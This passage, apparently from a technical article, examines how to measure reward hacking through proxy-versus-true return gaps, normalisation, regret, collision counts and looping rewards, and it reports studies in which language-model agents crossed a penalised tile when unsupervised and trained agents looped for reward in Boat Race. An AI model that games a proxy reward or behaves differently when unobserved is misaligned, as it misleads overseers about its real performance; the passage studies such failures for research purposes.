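Both returns need the same pair of references. Dividing each return by its highest achievable value can distort the gap, because a gaming policy may have the highest proxy return. If 10 is the most a robot can earn on the patrol proxy, the looper scores 1 on the proxy and the patroller scores 0.6. The patroller then appears to have a gap of −0.4, and the looper's gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.83. The high reference must also have a higher return than the low one on both rewards. For instance, the patroller and the rammer can't serve as a pair because they tie on the proxy, so the formula would divide by zero.

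The results of Laidlaw and colleagues show how much the choice of scale can change the apparent size of the gap. For four of their environments, they report the median true return of a base policy, a policy trained on the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward. The last column below uses a scale on which the base policy is 0 and the policy trained on the true reward is 1.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Proxy-trained policy, normalised |
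|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | −40.8 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | −1.8 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | −18.0 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | −1.3 |

The fall from the base policy is almost ten times as large in diabetes as in traffic when measured in raw points, but less than half as large on the normalised scale. The normalised traffic figure is so extreme partly because the base policy, which imitates human driving, was already close to the best policy in the table. A study should therefore report the reference returns as well as the normalised score.

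The normalised score can also exceed 1. In the tomato gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a policy on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the states and actions that the base policy usually visits. This policy reached a true return of 9.17, a normalised score of 1.24, which is higher than that of the policy trained directly on the true reward.

### Subtracting the starting policy's gap

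Wahi suggests another correction, which is to report g(π) − g(π₀), where π₀ is the policy before optimisation. This separates the errors that optimisation added from those the proxy made from the start. It removes a constant offset, which appears in both gaps, but not the effect of units.

He illustrates the problem with a made-up system that has five possible outputs. He gives each output a starting probability, a proxy reward and a true reward, with both rewards between 0 and 1. He then shifts probability towards outputs with high proxy reward, within a limit, to imitate editing a model's instructions. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor outputs, and proxy B overrates a poor output that is already common.

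| | Proxy return, start → end | True return, start → end | Gap, start → end | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.300 → 0.792 | 0.309 → 0.603 | −0.008 → 0.189 | 0.197 |
| Proxy B | 0.751 → 0.870 | 0.309 → 0.042 | 0.442 → 0.828 | 0.386 |

With proxy B, more than half of the final gap of 0.828 existed before any optimisation, so reporting only the final figure would wrongly attribute that part to the optimiser. With proxy A, the gap grew as the proxy came to overstate the true return, but the true return nearly doubled. Calling this gaming would be a mistake, because the system got better at its task.

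The change in the gap equals the change in proxy return minus the change in true return. The gap therefore increases when the proxy return rises and the true return falls, whatever the units, but it also increases when both rise and the proxy return rises faster. In the patrol example, improving from the weak agent to the patroller raises both returns by 4, so the gap stays at 0. If the proxy is multiplied by 10, the same improvement increases the gap by 36. For this reason, Wahi says that neither the gap nor its change can replace the two returns.

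How far a policy has moved from its starting point is no substitute for measuring the gap. Wahi measures the distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and shows that

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M√(d/2),

where d is the divergence and M is the width of the range in which the proxy's errors lie. This limits how much the gap can change but doesn't predict how much it will. In an example with three outputs and a starting gap of 0.33, a policy that moves by 0.280 lowers the gap to 0.15, while one that moves by only 0.013 raises it to 0.40. The small move went towards the one output that the proxy overrated.

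### Regret and harm

Reinforcement learning researchers often measure performance by regret, which is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. On true return, the patroller's regret is 0, the weak agent's is 4, the looper's is 5, and the rammer's and the idle robot's are both 6. This regret doesn't include the proxy return, so it has the same weakness as reporting true return alone.

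Some papers divide regret by the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. If a patrol robot could collide on every step, the worst true return would be −40, and the looper's normalised regret would be 5/46, or 0.11. The looper neglected five of its six stations, but its regret looks small because the range extends down to the return of a robot that collides on every step.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to both ends of this scale. A policy can fall short of the best and still do good, so regret doesn't separate useful agents from harmful ones. The worst case describes a malicious agent, but they are concerned with agents that cause damage while pursuing some other goal. They instead propose the baseline value, which is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent, so an agent that scores below it has made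 things worse.

By this standard, the rammer's true return of 0 makes it no better than having no robot, and one more collision would make it harmful. The right baseline depends on the environment, though. In the traffic simulator, the fair comparison is with a human driver in place of the agent, because an idle car would be an obstacle.

To grade how bad a harmful outcome is, Marklund and colleagues add an orthogonal value, the expected true return of a very simple course of events that has no connection to what the designer wants. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

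V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In their example gridworld, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that gets 3.9 has destroyed half of the value and is catastrophic to degree 0.5. This scale also uses two reference values, but it measures the severity of harm rather than gaming. The baseline value is the part of the scale that is useful for most gaming experiments.

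### A base policy as the threshold

Instead of the size of the gap, Laidlaw and colleagues use a yes-or-no test against a base policy. In symbols, their requirement that the proxy correlate with the true reward is

r = E[ ((R̃(s, a) − m̃)/σ̃) × ((R(s, a) − m)/σ) ] > 0.

Here R̃ is the proxy reward and R is the true reward. The average runs over the states and actions that the base policy visits, m̃ and m are the mean rewards there, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. A policy π optimised for the proxy counts as hacking if its true return satisfies

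J(π) < J(base).

They call the proxy hackable if some policy that maximizes proxy return meets this condition. Changing the units or adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect the correlation. It also doesn't affect the comparison of true returns, as long as episodes have a fixed length.

If the weak agent is the base policy for the patrol robot, proxy and true reward agree on every step, because the agent never revisits a station or hits anything, so r = 1. If training on the proxy then produces the looper, this counts as hacking under the test, because the looper's true return of 1 is below the weak agent's 2. It doesn't count as hacking if the base policy is a robot that visits one station in every second episode, because that robot's true return is 0.5. The test can't be used with an idle base policy, because its rewards never vary and the correlation is undefined.

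The usual alternative is a fixed threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues cite earlier work that assumes the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than some constant c in any state. They reject this because, in realistic cases, the difference can be arbitrarily large in some states, such as when a car never leaves the on-ramp and its commute time is unlimited. A threshold on the gap also depends on the units, as the patroller's gap of 54 shows. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* requires the proxy to greatly exceed the true reward but gives no number for "greatly". A base policy at least gives a threshold that other researchers can measure by running the policy themselves.

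Their test compares only true returns, so it can misclassify failed training as reward hacking. Suppose the base policy is the patroller, and training on the proxy fails and produces the weak agent. The trained robot's true return is 2 and the patroller's is 6, so the robot would count as a hacker if "optimised for the proxy" meant only that someone had tried to optimise it. A study that uses the test should therefore also show that the trained policy beat the base policy on proxy return.

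Laidlaw and colleagues use a scale that would do this in the same paper's main theorem, where they divide each policy's improvement over the base policy by the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. The weak agent earns 1 point on 2 of its 20 steps, so its mean reward per step is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The looper averages 0.5 per step on the proxy and 0.05 on the true reward. With the weak agent as the base policy, the looper is 1.33 standard deviations better on the proxy and 0.17 worse on the true reward, whatever units the rewards are in.

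The theorem uses this scale to guarantee a minimum true return, given the proxy return, the correlation r and a measure of how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits. The base policy never makes the looper's revisits, which is why a correlation of 1 did not prevent the gaming.

### The formulas applied to language-model agents

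Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld results are a good test of these measures because they give both proxy and true returns for the same models in environments with very different rewards. Çağatan and Zhao converted all nine environments of AI Safety Gridworlds to text. At each step, a model received the grid as characters, its own symbol, the four possible moves, and its last four observations and actions, and had to reason about its situation before choosing a move. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Thinking without any training on the tasks, each for 100 episodes per environment across five random seeds.

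In four environments the two rewards are identical, so the gap is zero by design. All the models did well in two of those, Island Navigation and "whisky and gold". In Distributional Shift, where the layout changes, average returns ranged from −54.67 to −6.54, so an agent can fail badly even when the gap is zero. The table gives Wahi's signed gap, observed return minus hidden return, for the other five environments.

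| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.40 | 14.70 | 17.10 | 13.50 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −0.63 | −15.59 | −39.33 | −42.91 |
| Sokoban | 8.90 | 6.40 | 8.30 | 9.50 |
| Boat Race | −4.98 | −3.23 | −10.88 | −24.35 |
| Tomato Watering | 7.08 | 9.85 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

Absent Supervisor is the simplest case. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. The only difference between the two is that the hidden reward subtracts 30 points when the model crosses the marked tile unsupervised, so the gap of 14.70 means the model did this in 49 of its 100 episodes. That is nearly every episode in which one would expect the supervisor to be away.

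GPT-5-mini's gap of about 15 doesn't by itself show whether the model took advantage of the supervisor's absence. According to Çağatan and Zhao, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini's hidden return is consistent with this, since crossing the tile every time would leave 20 points minus one for each step. An agent that took the shortcut only when unsupervised would have the same gap but a higher observed return, because it would never incur the visible penalty.

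In Boat Race, the raw gap (observed minus hidden return) has the wrong sign. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two cells, yet its gap was negative, with an observed return of 9.43 and a hidden return of 12.66. Qwen3 Thinking completed laps properly and had a far more negative gap, with 24.07 observed and 48.42 hidden. Completing laps properly earns about twice as many hidden points as observed ones, so even a looping agent can have a negative gap.

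Scaling returns between two reference policies corrects this. Suppose Qwen3 Thinking is set to 1 and an untrained Qwen2.5-7B to 0. The latter is a much smaller model that averaged −24.20 on the observed reward and −23.08 on the hidden one. GPT-5-mini then scores 0.70 on the observed reward and 0.50 on the hidden one. With GPT-4.1-mini as the low reference, it scores 0.66 and 0.43. With either low reference, GPT-5-mini did relatively better on the reward it could game.

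The signed gap and the absolute gap are both misleading for Safe Interruptibility, which has the largest differences in the table. Qwen3 Thinking's signed gap of −42.91 arose because the model misread the switch-off tile. The negative sign makes the result look like the opposite of gaming, while an absolute measure would rank it as the worst failure in the study. No formula applied to the two returns could have revealed the misreading.

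In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. Çağatan and Zhao say the two GPT models have large gaps there, including 7.08 for GPT-4.1-mini, but they don't see a large divergence in Sokoban, a box-pushing task where the same model has a gap of 8.90. They don't give a scale for judging gaps, but they may be right, since 7.08 is almost twice GPT-4.1-mini's hidden return of 3.64 in Tomato Watering, while 8.90 is less than a third of its hidden return of 28.52 in Sokoban.

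Dividing returns by the study's approximate maximum scores would be a mistake. In Tomato Watering, the maxima are about 55 observed and 15 hidden, and reaching 55 presumably requires the bucket. Dividing GPT-4.1-mini's returns by these maxima gives 0.19 observed and 0.24 hidden, which turns its gap negative. The maxima are also unreliable, since Qwen3 Thinking's hidden return of 48.42 in Boat Race exceeds the listed maximum of about 45. Çağatan and Zhao inferred the maxima from the original suite but changed the episode length, which may explain the mismatch.

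A fixed threshold is no better, because counting any gap above 5 as gaming would flag every model in Sokoban and none in Boat Race, the only environment where the study shows an agent going back and forth for reward. Averaging across environments doesn't help either, because positive and negative gaps cancel. GPT-5-mini's five gaps, for example, average only 2.4.

These untrained results may not show gaming at all. The prompts did not state the goal, and the published templates have no place for rewards. A gap therefore shows that the model's behavior scored differently on the two rewards, not that the model was pursuing the observed one. To check whether the missing goal explained the poor results, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden return rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so the missing instruction mattered a great deal, though the model still scored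 well below Qwen3 Thinking, which got no such instruction. Qwen3 Instruct's gap went from −10.88 to −15.14, a change that does not reveal the improvement.

Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether more computation would help in Boat Race. Giving Qwen3 Instruct a longer reasoning limit left its hidden return at −10.2. GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort reached 21.2, which they call comparable to its usual 12.66, although it is two-thirds higher.

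#### Training on the observed reward

The training experiments are better evidence of gaming, because there the models did learn from the observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Absent Supervisor, Boat Race, Island Navigation and Distributional Shift. They used GRPO, a method that runs several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others.

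Models of every size succeeded in Distributional Shift. In Island Navigation, the models learned to walk into the water, except for one 14B run that reached the goal and scored about 45.

In Boat Race, the trained 7B and 14B models went back and forth over a single arrow tile, earning about 22 observed points and a hidden return near 0. With the same references as before, the trained 7B model scores 0.96 on the observed reward and 0.32 on the hidden one. Its observed return was no higher than the 24.07 that Qwen3 Thinking earned by racing as intended, so the loop wasn't the only way to get a high proxy return. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration, since the models found the loop at once and never came across the full lap.

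In Absent Supervisor, several changes to the training made no lasting difference. The result was the same when credit went to individual steps rather than whole episodes, and when the model saw its last ten steps instead of two. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed that result. A small bonus for randomness in the model's output did not change it either, and a bonus ten times as large reduced the output to nonsense.

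Çağatan and Zhao's table shows gaps in the untrained models, although they write that these models showed no gap of the kind that emerged in training. In Absent Supervisor, the untrained 3B and 7B models had gaps of 5.4 and 6.0, and in Boat Race the untrained models' gaps ranged from −7.1 to −1.1. These are small compared with the 22-point gap in Boat Race after training, but not compared with the gaps in Absent Supervisor after training.

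There, two of the three 7B runs ended at about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the third stalled. The 14B model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, although Çağatan and Zhao stopped it before it had fully converged. These rounded figures give a gap of about 15 at both sizes, although Çağatan and Zhao say it narrowed in absolute terms at 14B. Subtracting the untrained models' gaps, 6 at 7B and 0 at 14B, suggests that training widened the gap more in the larger model, but this is weak evidence because the untrained 7B figure varied widely between seeds.

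Both returns rose by about 15 from 7B to 14B, possibly because the larger model learned to go around the tile when supervised but still crossed it when unsupervised. This would save 30 points on both rewards in half of its episodes, so each return would rise by about 15, minus the points lost by taking a longer route, and the gap would not change. The larger model's better hidden return would then come from learning to avoid the shortcut only when supervised. Counting tile crossings separately for supervised and unsupervised episodes would show whether this happened.

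## Counting collisions

In the patrol example, the true reward subtracts 2 points per collision, but another designer might have chosen a different penalty. If the penalty is c, the rammer's six stations and three collisions give it a true return of 6 − 3c, which is 6 when c = 0, 0 when c = 2 and −24 when c = 10. Its proxy return is always 6, so the signed gap is 0, 6 or 30 points for identical behaviour. The weak agent's true return is 2 whatever the penalty, so the rammer ties with it at c = 4/3, does better at smaller penalties and does worse at larger ones.

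Readers who prefer a different collision penalty can't recalculate the true return from the reported total alone. With a penalty of 2 per collision, a true return of 0 could come from six stations and three collisions, from two stations and one collision, or from a robot that never left its dock. Normalising the return doesn't help, because the penalty has already been subtracted. In the first case, if the study also reports the three collisions, readers can add back the 6 points and subtract whatever penalty they think is right.

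### The crash rate a reward accepts

The penalty for a collision implies a crash rate that the designer is willing to accept, but designers don't always work out what that rate is. Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed a way to calculate it in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents and studied ten of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They were able to apply the method to nine of the ten rewards.

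The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to the car that crashed.

The second test finds the crash rate at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If G is the return of a trip and p is the probability of arriving safely, the point of indifference satisfies

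G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash).

At that point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every trip that ends in a crash. The crashed trip covers half the route, so the distance driven per collision is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

For example, suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points if the car arrives, −100 if it crashes halfway and 0 if it stays parked. Then p is 0.5, so the car completes one trip per crash and drives 15 km per crash. A designer who uses this reward prefers driving to parking for any car that crashes less than once every 15 km.

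Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable. The comparison is rough, because Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by applying a risk factor of 37 to police-reported collisions, and a simulator may register bumps that nobody would report. One of the rewards also came from a racing game, and they say real-world standards shouldn't apply to it. Still, only a very large error could account for a factor of 2,000.

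By the same calculation, the collision penalty may have to be far larger than the reward for a round. Suppose that a collision ends the patrol robot's round after three stations. A full round earns 6 points, an idle robot earns 0 and a crashed round earns 3 − c, where c is the penalty. With a penalty of 2, a crashed round earns 1, so a robot that crashes every time scores higher than one that stays in its dock. Even with a penalty of 10, a robot can crash in up to 6 rounds out of 13 before it scores lower than an idle one. To reduce that limit to one round in 1,000, the designer would have to set the penalty at 5,997 points.

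Trained agents may crash rarely even when the collision penalty is small. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated drivers with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 0.75 per collision. A driver that reached its goal but collided once on every trip would still earn more than a parked one, yet on average only 0.44 percent of the drivers in a test scene collided. Researchers can calculate from the reward how often a driver could crash and still earn more than a parked one, but they have to count collisions to learn how often the trained policy crashes.

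### Separate figures for return and cost

Safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that must avoid harm while they learn or act, has a convention that avoids setting a price. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend giving the agent a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe events. The aim is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

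where J_r is the expected return of policy π, J_c is its expected cost and d is a limit that the designer chooses. If each collision costs 1, a designer who will accept one collision per 1,000 episodes can set d to 0.001.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons against using a single reward with a penalty. First, designers can't tell before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't ensure that the agent behaves safely during training, which matters if it learns in the physical world.

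OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) applied the convention to 18 benchmark environments. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's task performance, whether it keeps within the cost limit, and its cost rate, which is the average cost over the whole of training. Of these measures, only the cost rate distinguishes two policies that end up equally safe after very different numbers of accidents.

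Critics of this approach say that a designer can get the cost function wrong just as easily as the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks. Separate reporting is useful even if the critics are right, because readers can see and dispute a count that would otherwise be hidden in the return.

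Researchers in robot navigation follow the convention unevenly. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether indoor robots can reach a series of goals using a camera, and it reports goals reached and collisions per kilometre side by side. In training, however, algorithms that use costs receive a cost of 1 for each collision, and the reward also deducts 0.1 for it, so combining the two would penalise the same collision twice.

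*X-NavDP* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) penalised collisions in training but reported only success rates and path efficiency in its results tables. Success in simulation rose from 61.20 to 84.28 percent. The paper also says that the new policy chooses safer paths, but supports this with example trajectories rather than a collision count. According to Lee and colleagues, two navigation benchmarks, the Habitat Challenge and GOAT-Bench, ignore collisions, and a third, HabiCrowd, counts only collisions with pedestrians.

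### Collisions in successful episodes

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, counted the collisions that a success rate leaves out. They tested six published agents that navigate simulated homes by following written directions, such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table". Under the standard measure, an agent succeeds if it stops within 3 m of the goal in at most 500 actions, with no penalty for collisions. The study ran each agent, without further training, on the same 1,839 episodes of the R2R-CE benchmark.

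They call an episode a "dirty success" if the agent reaches the goal but collides at least once on the way. The dirty-success rate is the share of successful episodes that are dirty.

The experiments also varied what happens when an agent hits an obstacle. In the sliding setting, which is common in this field, an agent that walks into a wall glides along it. In the blocking setting, the agent stays where it is. The table gives percentages for sliding, then blocking. The last column is the share of an agent's actions that caused a collision, averaged over episodes.

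| Agent | Success rate | Dirty-success rate | Actions that collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 → 50.5 | 41.7 → 42.3 | 4.0 → 13.9 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 → 41.5 | 40.2 → 31.8 | 4.9 → 21.0 |
| OmniNav | 67.5 → 31.4 | 56.8 → 48.4 | 4.9 → 30.5 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 → 27.7 | 38.5 → 17.6 | 6.8 → 41.4 |
| CMA | 30.2 → 12.1 | 40.9 → 23.3 | 8.0 → 62.4 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 → 10.4 | 41.5 → 20.9 | 6.1 → 53.3 |

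With sliding, between 38.5 and 56.8 percent of successes were dirty, and the agent with the highest success rate also had the highest dirty-success rate. On RxR-CE, a benchmark with longer routes, the two agents tested had dirty-success rates of 79.1 and 78.3 percent. Across the six agents, the median first contact in a dirty success came 32 to 46 percent of the way through the episode, so the collisions were not limited to the end of a route.

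Blocking reduced every agent's success rate and changed their ranking. OmniNav fell from first to third, and ETP-R1 took the lead. Readers therefore can't compare a paper's agent with others unless the paper states which setting it used. Among the papers with standard results that Pham and colleagues surveyed, they found only three that did.

The dirty-success rate fell for five of the six agents under blocking, even though they collided more. Depending on the agent, 44 to 91 percent of the episodes that were dirty successes with sliding became failures with blocking, compared with 11 to 42 percent of the clean successes. The rate fell because collisions made more episodes fail, and failures don't count towards it. A study should report the dirty-success rate alongside the success rate and a count of collisions over all episodes.

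To test whether the collisions caused the failures, Pham and colleagues added a guard, a program that cancels risky forward moves and turns the agent towards open space. With blocking, the guard removed 62 to 98 percent of collision steps in five agents and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. With sliding, it changed success rates by less than 1 point, but the share of episodes that succeeded without any collision rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. A study that reported only success rates would have missed that improvement.

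These results don't show that the agents were gaming a reward. Many of their successes depended on sliding, but Pham and colleagues didn't investigate whether training had taught the agents to use it. The results also don't measure damage, since a collision here means only that the simulator shortened a forward move at the edge of the walkable floor. The figures for ETPNav may overstate how much blocking would harm the full system, because Pham and colleagues switched off its routine for retrying blocked moves in other directions.

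### What counts as one collision

The rammer's three collisions could be three separate crashes or three steps spent pushing against the same wall. If the designer penalizes each uninterrupted contact rather than each step, the rammer loses 2 points for pushing against one wall instead of 6. Its true return is then 4, higher than the weak agent's.

Pham and colleagues count both collision steps, which are single actions that cause contact, and collision events, which are unbroken runs of such steps. With blocking, CMA averaged more collision steps per episode than StreamVLN (299.8 versus 201.5) but far fewer collision events (3.63 versus 46.78). CMA tended to push against an obstacle for about 80 steps at a time, whereas StreamVLN made many short contacts. Events are the better measure of how often a robot hits something, and steps are the better measure of how long it keeps pushing.

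A safety measure can reduce collision steps but increase collision events. The guard reduced CMA's collision steps from 299.8 to 6.3 per episode, but its events rose from 3.63 to 5.78 because the guard broke long pushes into several short contacts. When Pham and colleagues merged events within 12 actions of each other, every agent had fewer events with the guard than without it. They recommend reporting both steps and events.

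The method of detection can matter even more. Some navigation software infers a collision when an agent tries to move forward but barely moves. A sliding agent keeps moving, so this method misses most of its contacts. It classified 77.7 to 87.6 percent of the episodes with contact as clean, and it gave ETP-R1 a dirty-success rate of 6.4 percent instead of 41.7 percent. X-NavDP registers a collision when the contact force exceeds 6.5 newtons or rises by more than 2 newtons, so gentle contact may not count.

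Some training methods also discount repeated contacts. In X-NavDP, a collision within 1 m of the previous one counts as a repeat, and each repeat is penalized 10 percent less than the collision before it. A robot that hit the same spot 30 times would receive the penalty for about 9.6 collisions. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that drops a collision from the stored training data if the robot's heading has hardly changed since the last one. Both methods are reasonable ways to keep a stuck robot from dominating training, but with them, neither the total penalty nor the stored data gives an accurate count of collisions.

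### When a collision ends the episode

In many studies, the first collision ends the episode, so no episode can contain more than one. The agent also has less time to earn reward. Suppose the rammer first collides after reaching two stations. If the episode ends there, its returns are (2, 0) with one collision, instead of (6, 0) with three. Its proxy return then matches the weak agent's, and readers can't tell that the rammer would have reached all six stations.

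A collision that ends the episode can also be attractive to an agent that loses points at every step, as walking into the water was in Island Navigation. A study should therefore state the termination rule along with the penalty.

The number of collisions that ends an episode may differ between training and evaluation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues allowed a robot several collisions per training episode, so that it could retry a difficult spot, but ended each evaluation episode at the first collision. With a limit of two collisions in training, the robot succeeded in 80 percent of tests in an unfamiliar environment, compared with 74 percent for robots trained with the usual limit of one. These success rates can be compared because the evaluation rule was the same for both groups, but collisions per training episode cannot, because one group could have twice as many before a reset. Cornelisse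 and colleagues avoided this problem by letting agents continue after a collision in both training and testing.

### Rates per episode, step and distance

When a collision ends the episode, collisions per kilometre are more informative than collisions per episode. In RVN-Bench, the weakest method in the test scenes collided 465.4 times per kilometre, or about once every 2 m, while the strongest collided 3.6 times per kilometre, or about once every 280 m. A count per episode would have hidden most of this difference, because neither method could collide more than once per episode.

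A study should also report the raw collision counts behind its rates. Lee and colleagues tested three versions of one navigation model on a physical robot for 20 episodes each. The version trained on real-world data had 223.5 collisions per kilometre, and the version trained in simulation had 196.4, which they describe as substantially lower. If each episode ended at the first collision, as in the benchmark, each rate comes from at most 20 collisions, and chance could easily explain the 12 percent difference.

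Averages over groups of agents raise a similar problem. Suppose one traffic scene has two cars, another has ten, and a single car collides. If that car is in the smaller scene, the two scenes' collision rates average 25 percent. If it is in the larger scene, they average 5 percent. In both cases, 8.3 percent of all cars collided. Cornelisse and colleagues report their results both by scene and by agent for this reason.

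Human interventions can also lower the collision count. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a driver who takes over more readily may prevent collisions, raising the distance per collision but lowering the distance per disengagement. A study in which a person or a program can override the agent should count overrides as well as collisions.

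### Low counts from agents that hardly move

An agent can get a perfect collision count by doing nothing. This is a risk during training because a high collision penalty can teach an agent to stay still before it has learned to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually, while keeping the true reward fixed.

A study should therefore report what the agents achieved alongside the collision count. Cornelisse and colleagues add a category for agents that neither crashed nor left the road but still failed to reach their goals, which would include a car that stayed parked. In the test scenes, 0.14 percent of agents fell into this category and 99.81 percent reached their goals, so inactivity can't explain the low collision rate. The figures also imply that nearly nine in ten of the agents that collided still reached their goals, so a success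 rate alone would have hidden those collisions.

Reporting distance travelled also helps, but it doesn't show whether the agent went anywhere difficult. The looper moves on every step and never collides, because it keeps using the same safe doorway. It is fairer to give the agents the same routes, as Pham and colleagues did, and report how much of each route they completed. Pham and colleagues also recorded near misses and the time agents spent close to surfaces, which can distinguish a careful agent from a lucky one.

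A count of zero is weak evidence when the agent has had few chances to collide. If a robot enters 300 different stations without a collision, and the entries are independent, one can be 95 percent confident that its collision rate is below about 1 in 100 entries. The weak agent had no collisions, but it made only two entries.

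## Counting revisits

The looper never hits anything, so its fault shows up in its nine rewarded revisits and not in its collision count. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace many cases of reward hacking to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up. Their example is a racing agent that loops through checkpoints instead of finishing the race.

### Cycles that pay

If a proxy rewards an entry or a step of progress without tracking what it has already rewarded, an agent can collect the reward many times by undoing the achievement and repeating it. The patrol robot's door sensors have this flaw. Randløv and Alstrøm's reward for training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), had the same flaw. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) that the agent was rewarded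 for moving closer to a goal rather than for reaching it, and that it learned to circle the goal at varying distances without ever getting there.

A designer can look for this flaw before training anything. Take a path that ends in the state where it began, and add up the proxy reward along it, including any penalty per step. If the path runs s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ = s₀, the loop pays when

R(s₀, s₁) + R(s₁, s₂) + … + R(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) > 0.

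The looper earns 1 point for entering a station and 0 for leaving it, so it earns 1 point every two steps. If the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses none for moving away, a circuit that takes it 10 m closer and then 10 m further away earns 10 points. Subtracting 1 point for each metre it moves away would bring that total to zero.

The path must end in the same full state it started in. For the patrol robot, that state includes the stations it has already visited, so the first trip into a station changes the state even if the robot comes back to the same cell. It helps to run the circuit twice and add up the rewards from only the second circuit. For the looper, the second circuit earns 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

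A loop can yield proxy reward and still return less than patrolling. When the designer cut the proxy reward for a revisit to 0.1, the looper's proxy return fell to 1.9, well below the patroller's 6. But the looper's return keeps growing with time, whereas the patroller runs out of new stations. In any episode longer than 102 steps, the looper would overtake a patroller that stops after its round. Lengthening the episodes can therefore give an agent an incentive to loop that it didn't have before.

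### Why potential-based shaping doesn't pay for loops

Reward shaping is safe from this problem if it has the form described by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential function φ, which gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. The agent then receives, on top of its original reward,

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

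for each move from state s to state s′. Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping rewards along a path add up to

[φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [φ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + [φ(sₙ) − φ(sₙ₋₁)] = φ(sₙ) − φ(s₀).

Each middle term is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. In a cycle, sₙ and s₀ are the same state, so those two terms also cancel and the total is zero.

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, and that no other form guarantees this in every environment. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lack this form. For the undiscounted case, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) advise designers to make the shaping rewards around any closed path sum to zero. In one of the slides' examples of failure, a soccer robot that gets a bonus for getting the ball may earn more from touching it repeatedly than from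 scoring.

### The test with discounting

With γ below 1, the shaping rewards around a single cycle usually don't sum to zero. The discounted total along a path is γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀). In a cycle, sₙ = s₀, so the total is (γⁿ − 1)φ(s₀). This is positive whenever φ(s₀) is negative, as it is when the potential is minus the distance to the goal.

For example, suppose a robot 10 m from its goal steps to 9 m and back, with γ = 0.99. The shaping reward is 1.09 for the step forward and −0.90 for the step back, so the discounted total is 1.09 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 0.199. The robot earns no more from this loop than from standing still at 10 m for two steps, which gives 0.10 per step and the same discounted total of 0.199.

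The discounted test should therefore compare the loop with another route that has the same start, end and number of steps. Potential-based shaping gives all such routes the same total. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), which treats potential shaping as the gradient of a function, extends this result to endless paths. If a reward is bounded and passes the paper's local test for being such a gradient, any two endless paths from the same state have the same discounted total. The loop fails the comparison because it earns 1 point while a waiting robot earns nothing.

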